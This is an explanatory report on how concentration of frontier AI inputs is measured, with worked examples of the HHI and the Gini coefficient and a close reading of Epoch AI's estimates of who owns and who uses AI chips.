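# Measuring How Concentrated Frontier AI Is: Compute, Talent and Data

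## What concentration means and how it is calculated

A frontier AI developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. It needs three inputs in large amounts: compute (computing capacity, mostly specialised chips), researchers who know how to use it, and data for the model to learn from. Developers use compute for early experiments, for the training run (the long computation that produces a model from data), and for inference (running the finished model for users).

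Concentration is how much of an input, such as compute, talent or data, a few holders have. Any figure for it depends on who counts as a holder, what counts as holding, and what the total includes, so two careful people can get very different numbers from the same records.

Competition authorities want concentration figures because companies that control an input can come to control the market that depends on it. In July 2024 the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the two US antitrust agencies published a *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024). According to a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, *Joint statement on competition in generative AI by global competition authorities*, the authorities are concerned that a few companies could exploit their control of specialised chips, computing power, large-scale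 data and expertise, which are all crucial for building these models.

For governments, the holder that matters is often a country. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the AI supply chain, traces the idea that a state can turn lopsided trade dependence into political power to Albert Hirschman's 1945 work. Its recurring example is gallium, a metal used in chips. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary supply. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The danger is losing access to the metal, since gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep rise in its price would barely affect the price of the chip.

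People concerned with AI safety have a different reason to count developers. A handful of companies might find it easier than fifty would to agree on more testing or a slower pace, but they might also watch each other closely and race, or agree on something that harms everyone else. Antitrust officials have long treated easy coordination as a threat. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the rules American agencies use to judge mergers, warns that high concentration may lead to more coordination among the remaining competitors. Supporters of government oversight see concentration as an opportunity. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024, as Akimitsu reports, that compute is unusually governable, partly because so few firms make it and partly because officials can detect it, count it and deny people access to it.

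### Four indices and an invented example

Suppose four companies hold all of some input, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent.

The simplest summary is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest $k$ holders. With shares $s_1, s_2, \dots$ in per cent, largest first:

$$C_k = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k$$

Here $C_2$ is 70 per cent. The US Census Bureau publishes such ratios for the top 4, 8, 20 and 50 firms in American industries (ITIF, *Monopoly Myths*, 2020). They are easy to grasp but leave out a lot of information. Shares of 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent also give a $C_2$ of 70 per cent, although the leader is now much further ahead.

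The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) uses every share. It is the sum of their squares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

For the four companies, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives the biggest holders most of the weight, and in this example the leader contributes more than half of the total. The index is 10,000 when one holder has everything. With $n$ holders, its minimum is $10{,}000/n$, which occurs when all shares are equal. Some researchers write shares as fractions instead of percentages, so the index runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.30 in this example.

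An HHI of 3,000 means little to most people. Dividing 10,000 by it gives the effective number, an interpretation that Akimitsu credits to Adelman's work of 1969:

$$N = \frac{10{,}000}{\text{HHI}}$$

In the example $N$ is 3.3. The four unequal companies are as concentrated as 3.3 equal ones would be.

The Gini coefficient measures something else, the inequality among all the holders on the list. It takes the gap between every pair of holders, averages the gaps, and divides by twice the mean holding. Corrado Gini devised 13 coefficients, according to Ray (2021), in *Notes on "Notes on the Gini Coefficient(s)"*, and two of them remain in wide use. The version that gives the Ginis in this example is

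$$G = \frac{1}{2\mu n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|y_i - y_j|$$

where $y_i$ is what holder $i$ has and $\mu$ is the mean. The six gaps between the four companies are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10 points, which add up to 100. The double sum counts each gap twice, so it comes to 200. The mean is 25 and $n$ is 4, which gives $G = 200/(2 \times 25 \times 16) = 0.25$. The other version has $n(n-1)$ in place of $n^2$ and gives 0.33 for the same four companies. On a long list the two nearly coincide, but on a list of five or ten laboratories it matters which one the analyst used.

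### Reading a published Gini

Adding 96 companies that hold none of the input leaves the HHI at 3,000, because the square of zero is zero, and the effective number at 3.3. The Gini rises from 0.25 to 0.97, even though no company has gained or lost anything.

The arithmetic is general. If a list of $n$ holders has a Gini of $G$, adding $z$ holders with nothing produces

$$G_{\text{new}} = \frac{nG + z}{n + z}$$

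and as $z$ grows this approaches 1 whatever $G$ was to begin with. Three very different industries, each on a list of 100 names, show how little room remains:

| Holdings | $C_2$ | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20 and 10, no others listed | 70% | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| 40, 30, 20 and 10, plus 96 with nothing | 70% | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.97 |
| Four with 25 each, plus 96 with nothing | 50% | 2,500 | 4 | 0.96 |
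| One with everything, plus 99 with nothing | 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.99 |

On a list of 100 companies, a monopoly and an even split among four companies differ by only 0.03 on the Gini but by a factor of four on the HHI. A Gini above 0.9 for chip ownership, for example, may therefore be high mainly because the analyst used a long list. Interpreting it requires knowing how many holders the list includes and how companies qualified for it.

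Small entrants can push the HHI and the Gini in opposite directions. If the leader's share falls from 40 to 30 per cent and ten newcomers take 1 per cent each, most people would say the industry has become slightly less concentrated, and the HHI falls to 2,310. But the Gini rises from 0.25 to 0.66, because the calculation now includes ten very small firms. A rising Gini over several years is therefore weak evidence that the leaders are becoming more dominant.

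*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses news articles, press releases and company blogs to build a network of business relationships. For the compute and hardware part of the network, it reports a Gini of 0.881 but an HHI of only 0.054 (540 on the larger scale). Both are correct. The Gini is high because most of the 740 organisations listed have few recorded ties, and the HHI is low because activity at the top is spread over a fair number of firms. Both figures are based on shares of documented relationships, so neither describes who has the chips. The paper also gives the share of the strongest 10 per cent of actors, which is 74 organisations but is easily misread as the top ten.

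The HHI and the Gini can respond very differently to the same decisions about how to count holders, even when the data are complete. In *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) studied two cryptocurrency tokens, LINK and UNI, whose balances and transfers are all recorded on a public ledger. For UNI, defensible decisions about which accounts to count, and whether to group accounts under one operator, moved the HHI of holdings from 109 to 2,336 but moved the Gini by less than 0.003. Anyone who counts chips, researchers or data has to make similar decisions with much worse records.

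### Who holds what, and out of what total

**Laboratory, parent company or country.** An analyst can list either the laboratory or its parent company. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, for example, and xAI has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. The parent's total will include much that the laboratory never uses. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, notes that Google's compute is split between DeepMind, other internal uses and cloud customers. Partial ownership is harder to classify. Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies and labels training data, and analysts must judge whether Scale's data then counts as Meta's.

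Grouping holders always raises the HHI. If holders with shares $a$ and $b$ are counted as one, the index rises by $2ab$, so combining the 20 and 10 per cent companies in the example adds 400 points. If the 40 and 20 per cent companies are in one country and the 30 and 10 per cent companies are in another, the index is 5,200 by country, against 3,000 by company. In Akimitsu's figures for frontier models, the index by country is about ten times the index by company. The index by country also depends on whether companies are assigned to the country of their headquarters or their data centres are counted where they stand, because American companies often build abroad.

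When Liu and colleagues merged LINK accounts that shared an operator, the HHI of holdings rose from 135 to 562, mostly because seven equal reserve wallets now counted as a single holder. The Gini coefficient did not change to four decimal places.

**Ownership or use.** Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. This choice matters a great deal at the frontier because other companies own the vast majority of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. In the invented example, if the 40 per cent company rents half of its compute to a fifth company that owns none, the HHI by ownership is still 3,000, but the shares by use become 30, 20, 20, 20 and 10, which gives an HHI of 2,200.

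The right figure depends on the question. The figures for use are needed to identify which organisations could train a frontier model this year, but ownership is a better guide to which organisations could refuse to let that happen, since an owner can decline to renew a lease.

Concentration can be measured as a stock, which is what holders have on a given date, or as a flow, which is what they acquire or spend over a period. Compute has a common unit for each. The unit for stock is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a mixed collection of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A TPUv7, one of Google's own AI chips, performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch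 AI uses the 16-bit speed. These are theoretical speeds, so H100e does not account for memory, the links between chips or idle time.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. An H100 can theoretically perform roughly $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would perform about $1.7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 100 days, though real training runs are much slower.

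Stocks and flows can differ on which of two cases is more concentrated. In the ledgers that Liu and colleagues examined, UNI had a higher HHI than LINK for holdings (872 against 135) but a lower one for weekly transfers (386 against 421). The length of the period also affects the HHI for flows. LINK's weekly scores averaged 421 over thirteen weeks, but pooling the transfers from those weeks gave a score of 230, because an account that dominates one week may do little in the next. Companies that buy chips in large, occasional batches would produce the same effect in quarterly delivery figures.

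Analysts often have to use whichever figure is available, whether it measures a stock or a flow. Akimitsu uses shares of cloud revenue, a flow, in place of installed computing capacity, a stock, and labels the result a proxy. Epoch AI's stock estimate is closer to measuring installed capacity, but it relies mainly on the dates when chip makers book their revenue, and a cluster can start running weeks or months after its chips are delivered.

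Researchers and data have no common unit like the H100e. An analyst can count staff on a date or hires in a year, but a headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as the person who designed the model. For data, it is not even clear what to count.

Whether an analyst calculates shares of all AI or only of the frontier can change the HHI more than anything else. Suppose the four companies hold all the compute used for frontier models but only half of all AI compute, with the other half scattered among thousands of small users. Their shares of the wider total are 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, and the HHI drops from 3,000 to about 750. The wider total may be the right one, but it includes a lot of activity far from the frontier. Google and Meta, for instance, run their advertising and content recommendations on AI chips, and Epoch AI's totals include those chips.

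The 96 companies with none did not affect the HHI because their shares were zero. The small users here do have shares, but the analyst usually cannot name them. Akimitsu's rule is to count unnamed holders in the total but add no squared term for them, which assumes that each is tiny. This makes the index a lower bound, which is 750 in the example. If a single company held the unnamed half, the HHI would be 3,250. Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the world's AI compute to "Other", so for chips it matters whether unnamed holders are treated as tiny or as a single company.

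### The 1,800 mark and market power

Under the merger guidelines that US agencies issued in 2023, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. This threshold corresponds to an effective number of about 5.6 and falls between the scores for five equal firms (2,000) and six (1,667). The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30 per cent of the market. The companies can then offer evidence to rebut this presumption.

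The threshold for high concentration was 1,800 from 1982, rose to 2,500 in 2010, and returned to 1,800 in 2023. The agencies' new leadership kept the 2023 guidelines in February 2025, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), a study of servers that connect AI agents to outside tools, still gives the Justice Department's threshold as 0.25, which is equivalent to 2,500. Because a score of 2,000 is "moderate" under the 2010 guidelines and "high" under the current ones, readers need to know which guidelines a label is based on.

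A larger problem with applying the threshold to AI inputs is that the agencies use it for shares of a relevant market, meaning a set of products that customers treat as substitutes for one another. The chips a company keeps for its own models and the researchers it employs are not shares of a market in that sense. An HHI of 3,000 for chip ownership means that holdings are as concentrated as sales in a market that would worry the Justice Department, but it does not show that anyone is overcharging.

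Market power is a firm's ability to hold its prices above the competitive level, and economists have repeatedly warned against inferring it from concentration. Basu (2019), in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*, observes that rising concentration can mean either that firms face less competition or that competition is working and more efficient firms are winning customers. Even Shapiro (2019), who calls for stricter merger control in *Protecting Competition in the American Economy*, holds that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton (2019) cautioned against returning to the old habit of inferring market power directly from concentration, and called for studies of particular industries instead.

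They argue that where a market's boundaries are drawn can determine how concentrated it appears. Akimitsu cites research by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, which found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014. For example, a national chain that opens a shop in a town with one grocer raises national concentration while lowering it locally.

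Akimitsu thinks the objection is much weaker for single steps in making AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and a chip maker that needs one has no alternative. That seems right for ASML, but the argument depends on the lack of substitutes, which needs separate evidence because the HHI would also be 10,000 for a sole supplier whose customers could replace it within a year.

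## Who owns the world's AI chips

No public register lists the owners of AI chips. Chip makers rarely disclose how many they sell, and buyers almost never disclose how many they bought. The most complete public figures come from Epoch AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips each maker has sold, and its *AI Chip Owners* divides those chips among owners. Epoch AI publishes its code and data, so anyone can check the calculations, but many of the inputs are educated guesses.

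### From revenue to chips sold

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, and the company reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division and keeps the part that comes from computing hardware, leaving out networking equipment and software. It splits this among chip models, mostly using what executives say on earnings calls, and divides by an average price:

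$$\text{chips sold} = \frac{\text{revenue from a chip model}}{\text{average price of that model}}$$

The price is the least certain part of the estimate. Reported prices for the H100 run from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some reports give the price of a bare chip and others give a share of a server's price. Epoch AI's revenue split implies that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from its Hopper generation (the H100 and the H200, which has more memory) up to October 2025. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

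In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model has 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total number of chips is close to Huang's, but a Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100e, so if Huang's round numbers are accurate, the model is missing roughly 850,000 H100e.

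The number of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, takes more steps to estimate because Google buys them through the chip company Broadcom and does not publish volumes. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly $13 billion of this came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. It estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of silicon, memory and packaging. By this method, the TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make and Google about $12,000 to buy. For Amazon's main AI chip, Trainium2, Epoch AI relies on Amazon's statement in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million in place.

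Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo sampling to get an error range. Each uncertain input, such as the price of an H100 in 2024, has a range of plausible values. A program picks a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. The published estimate is the median result, and the 90 per cent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom. The intervals reflect only the chosen input ranges, so they don't account for errors in assumptions that every run shares.

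### Dividing Nvidia's chips among buyers

Nvidia does not publish sales by customer name, but it often says what share of its data-centre revenue comes from a group of large customers. Epoch AI combines these statements with estimates from two outside sources. The research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each big buyer acquired in 2024, and Bloomberg's analysts estimated each buyer's share of Nvidia's total revenue.

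Omdia attributes 485,000 chips to Microsoft in 2024, 40 per cent of the 1,199,000 it attributes to the five hyperscalers. Epoch AI assumes that the five supplied 45 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, which puts Microsoft's share of that revenue at 18 per cent. Bloomberg's figure is 19 per cent, which Epoch AI uses instead. Hyperscalers have little use for some Nvidia products, such as gaming chips, and the data-centre division brought in about 88 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Dividing 19 by 0.88 therefore puts Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue between 21 and 22 per cent, which Epoch AI records as 21.

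A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because big buyers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction $h$ of the market and pay a fraction $d$ less than everyone else, the number of chips they get per dollar exceeds the market average by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With $h$ at one half and $d$ between 5 and 10 per cent, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. Epoch AI puts Hopper sales in 2024 at about 2.7 million. Microsoft's 21 per cent would be 567,000 chips, and the discount raises that to between 580,000 and 600,000. (The real model does this for each quarter and chip type, so its answer will differ a little.)

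This is about a fifth more than Omdia's count. Omdia's total for Nvidia's sales is well below Epoch AI's, possibly because it covered only part of the year, so Epoch AI uses Omdia's proportions but not its total. Epoch AI chose the 45 per cent to match Bloomberg's total, with some added for Oracle, so the agreement between 18 and 19 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Omdia's count does provide independent evidence that Microsoft bought about twice as many chips as Meta, the next largest buyer.

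| | Omdia: chips bought in 2024 | Omdia, scaled to 45% of Nvidia's revenue | Bloomberg, January 2025: share of Nvidia's revenue | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: the same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 8% | 9% |
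| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | no estimate | about 5% | 7 to 8% |

Epoch AI had to use more judgement for the 2025 column, because the analysts' estimates stop around January of that year. It fitted its shares to Nvidia's statements, which changed in how they described the customer group. In the quarter to July 2024, Nvidia attributed roughly 45 per cent of data-centre revenue to "cloud service providers". For several quarters up to July 2025, it attributed about 50 per cent to *large* cloud service providers. Epoch AI takes both phrases to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and to exclude Meta, which has no cloud business. It also assumes that Nvidia counts the final customer, even when the chips pass through a server maker such as Dell.

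In the 2024 column, those four cloud companies add up to only about 42 per cent. To get closer to 50, Epoch AI raised its estimated shares for Amazon, Google and Oracle. It also raised Meta's, because if Meta had stayed at 11 per cent of Nvidia's sales, the portion of its capital spending going to Nvidia would have shrunk in 2025, which is implausible for a company spending more and more on AI. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said that its top five customers, now including Meta, made up slightly over half, so Epoch AI scaled all five shares down to total 53 per cent.

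Epoch AI uses a simpler allocation for other chips, crediting all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. For chips from AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, it again relies on Omdia, which estimates that Meta bought half of AMD's main AI chips in 2024 and Microsoft bought 30 per cent.

CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, discloses enough about its power capacity for Epoch AI to estimate its chip count by a separate method. It reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, which gives a good idea of how much power each chip needs. From CoreWeave's later power figures, Epoch AI estimates that it had about 850,000 H100e by the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, the chips it had running would have earned $4.9 billion that year, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

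### What the estimate shows

Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google is the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other four hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

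Five companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the HHI is probably between 1,150 and 1,450. That is as concentrated as seven to nine equal owners and below the 1,800 threshold in the American merger guidelines. Google's 25 per cent contributes 625 points. The other four hyperscalers share 46 per cent, which would add 529 points if they split it evenly and 702 if they split it 22, 12, 7 and 5. The remaining 29 per cent adds at most about 125 points, assuming no other owner has more than CoreWeave's share of about 4 per cent.

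The rise from 63 to 71 per cent is less certain than either level. Epoch AI's data on Google's chips begin in 2023 and its data on Amazon's in 2024, so the earlier figure leaves out hyperscalers' older chips. Some non-hyperscaler chips are missing too, but because Google has made TPUs for years, the omissions probably make the increase look bigger than it was. The dataset also omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI says these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's, and including them would raise the 71 per cent slightly.

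### Why 60 per cent and two-thirds also appear

Epoch AI also publishes other figures that seem to measure the same thing. One is that the five hyperscalers own around 60 per cent of compute, but this counts only Nvidia chips. Adding TPUs, all owned by Google, and Trainium chips, all owned by Amazon, raises the share to 71 per cent.

Another comes from an Epoch AI newsletter, which put the five companies' share of all compute at about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024. A counting error probably explains the difference. On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had been counting Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5 per cent. Dividing 71 and 63 by 1.05 gives 68 and 60, almost exactly the newsletter's figures. The error may not explain all of it, since the announcement of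 the dataset on 6 April already put the share at over 70 per cent. Two weeks after the correction, Epoch AI also added an estimate of smuggled chips, which increases the total and so lowers everyone else's share.

The hyperscalers' share also depends on whether Oracle is included, and some people leave it out. The size of the double count suggests that Oracle had about 5 per cent of the world's compute, so the other four would have about 66 per cent.

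### Nvidia's customers in 2026

Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final, so its latest ownership share is still 71 per cent. In May 2026, Nvidia began to split its data-centre revenue into "Hyperscale", meaning public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and a second category for AI clouds, industry and other businesses (Nvidia, 2026). This split is much more precise than "about half", but the definition of "Hyperscale" does not name the companies, and they may not be the same five.

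The split also changed soon after it appeared. For the quarter to April 2026, The Fifth Person, an investment site, gives Hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion, half of the total. Three months later the venture capitalist Tunguz, in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, reported that Hyperscale had grown by 13 per cent since April and everything else by 25 per cent. Those growth rates and the July revenue in S&P Global (2026) imply that Hyperscale revenue in the April quarter was about $43 billion, or 57 per cent of the total. Nvidia seems to have moved customers who spend about $5 billion a quarter into Hyperscale.

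The table uses published revenue where it exists and otherwise uses revenue worked back from growth rates. The October figure is from *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026).

| Quarter to | Hyperscale revenue | Share of data-centre revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24bn | 59% | worked back from growth to July 2026 |
| April 2026 | $37.9bn | 50% | as first reported |
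| April 2026 | $43bn | 57% | worked back from growth to July 2026 |
| July 2026 | $48.7bn | 55% | as reported |
| October 2026 | $60.1bn | 56% | as reported |

Epoch AI had to guess the shares for 2025 from vague statements, and its guesses add up to nearly 60 per cent. Nvidia's later figures roughly match that total, at 59 per cent for mid-2025.

Excluding the first version of the April figure, the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales has fallen by a few percentage points since 2025, though the fall may be larger. According to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the company's November call, revenue from other customers nearly tripled in the year to October 2026. If so, hyperscalers must have accounted for about two-thirds of sales in the quarter ending in October 2025, for which Nvidia gave no breakdown at the time. Part of the recent growth outside Hyperscale came from frontier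 developers that have begun to build their own data centres.

Nvidia's figures leave out the hyperscalers' own chips, so they don't show how the 71 per cent share has changed. Epoch AI cites forecasts that more than 4 million TPUs will be produced in 2026, about double the 2025 number. Most will go to Google, though Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth and could get 10 to 20 per cent of the year's production.

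### How wrong the shares could be

Nvidia discloses much more about the hyperscalers as a group than about any one of them. The evidence on Amazon and Google is especially thin. In August 2024 Bloomberg attributed 7 per cent of Nvidia's revenue to Google's parent company and 6 per cent to Amazon. Five months later it attributed 5.6 per cent to Google's parent and 7.5 per cent to Amazon. Capital spending is a weak guide to how much each company buys from Nvidia, because both spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon also builds warehouses. Epoch AI gives them equal shares and thinks each probably bought between 5 and 15 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2025, partly because of press reports that each had placed Blackwell orders worth at least $10 billion.

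The only 2024 figure for Oracle comes from Omdia. The 2025 share is based on Oracle's capital spending, which was about half of Meta's and would suggest 6 per cent. Epoch AI raised this to between 7 and 8 per cent because Oracle leases its buildings and spends nearly all of its budget on equipment. That implies Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, about twice what Epoch AI thinks was running at its largest site, in Abilene, Texas. The estimate is plausible, but the comparison with Abilene is only a loose check.

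Mistakes of this kind mostly assign one hyperscaler's chips to another, so the five companies' combined share of 71 per cent can be about right even if their individual shares are not. Errors in the TPU count also have little effect on the combined share. Across Epoch AI's interval for TPUs, Google's share of the world total ranges from about 21 to about 27 per cent, but the combined share stays between 70 and 72 per cent.

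The combined figure is more sensitive to what Nvidia means by "about half". Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business...*, reported that the finance chief used the phrase in August 2026 for the other customers' share, which was actually 45 per cent. If Nvidia rounded as loosely in 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia chips could be out by five points. Nvidia supplies more than half but less than 80 per cent of the world's AI compute, so this would move the combined figure of 71 per cent by between 2.5 and 4 points.

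Epoch AI's estimate of how many Nvidia chips the hyperscalers own may be too high. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got shares of 18 per cent for Microsoft and 11 per cent for Meta in 2025, compared with the 21 and 13 per cent it uses. It also assumes that hyperscalers get a discount, based on research by SemiAnalysis, but Nvidia's management said on the November call, according to AlphaSense, that customers received the same pricing. Without a discount, hyperscalers would have 3 to 6 per cent fewer Nvidia chips than Epoch AI estimates.

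Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute falls under "Other", meaning owners outside the five hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of this group, but smaller AI clouds probably have most of the compute. Many of these clouds may be part of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States promote and companies usually own. Sovereign AI brought in 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. The group seems unlikely to include a single very large owner. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined, and an owner of that size elsewhere would need data centres that are hard to conceal. For chips, it is reasonable to assume that the owners in "Other" are small, at least until frontier developers own more of what they use.

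The estimates also depend on a few firms. Omdia supplies the split for Nvidia and AMD, and SemiAnalysis supplies many of the prices. Both sell their research, and Epoch AI sees only the part that is public. New information can change the estimates substantially. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36 per cent, mainly because experts told it that Google had switched to newer models faster than Epoch AI had assumed. In March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a number.

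## How much compute each leading laboratory uses

The five hyperscalers own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, but ownership is a poor guide to who builds frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that its compute bill for the same six months was $8.9 billion. Google and Meta own far more compute than their frontier laboratories use.

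The best public figures on compute use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier laboratory) and SpaceXAI (the former xAI). It counts a chip as used if it is operational and available to the laboratory for research, training or inference, even if it is sometimes idle. As with chip sales, the error ranges come from Monte Carlo sampling, and some inputs are guesses.

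### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI has reported that its computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into a number of chips.

The 1.9 gigawatts could be the power of whole sites, including cooling, or only the power that the computing equipment draws. The first reading would mean OpenAI had only about a million H100e, which seems too few. Epoch AI gives that reading a 10 per cent chance and otherwise assumes the second. After small adjustments for rounding and reporting errors, its median estimate is 1,950 megawatts.

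An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt can run about 690 of them. A GB200, from the Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but is worth 2.53 H100e, which makes a megawatt of GB200s worth about 1,210 H100e. The mix therefore matters a great deal, and OpenAI has not disclosed it. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, with a delay for installation. Across the whole fleet, including some older and much weaker A100s, this works out at roughly 890 H100e per megawatt:

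$$1{,}950 \text{ MW} \times 890 \text{ H100e per MW} \approx 1.74 \text{ million H100e}$$

Epoch AI assumes an installation delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. A longer delay means fewer Blackwell chips in the fleet, and this alone can change the estimate by about a sixth in either direction.

OpenAI's spending provides a check on the estimate based on power. OpenAI reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If the spending grew smoothly, it reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Using typical rental prices, Epoch AI converts OpenAI's spending into 1.64 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. At $24 billion a year, that is about $1.70 per H100e-hour. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI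 prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions.

The 1.74 million figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including those chips might increase the figure by up to 25 per cent, but OpenAI may not be able to switch them to research. Converting electrical power to a number of chips will also get harder, because the conversion is based on all of OpenAI's chips being Nvidia's. That was nearly true in 2025, but Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that OpenAI will rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips.

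### Anthropic and a rival's memo

Epoch AI starts its estimate of Anthropic's capacity from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put the figure at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI was advertising its own lead, as Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

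Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 accounts for about 52 per cent of the power and provides 754 H100e per megawatt, against 977 for the other chips. This gives an average of about 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's assumed share from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the total by only 15 per cent.

Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which is 42 per cent of OpenAI's bill, but the memo's figure for its power is about three-quarters of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's spending grew smoothly and it paid the same price per H100e as OpenAI, it was renting fewer than 800,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which is below the lower bound of Epoch AI's interval.

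Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that its chips were cheaper. The prospectus is evidence against a large late surge. Tully gives a compute cost of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first, close to the roughly $3.1 billion that smooth growth through 2025 would have led to. So lower prices probably explain most of the gap, unless the memo's figures were too generous. Trainium2 chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips.

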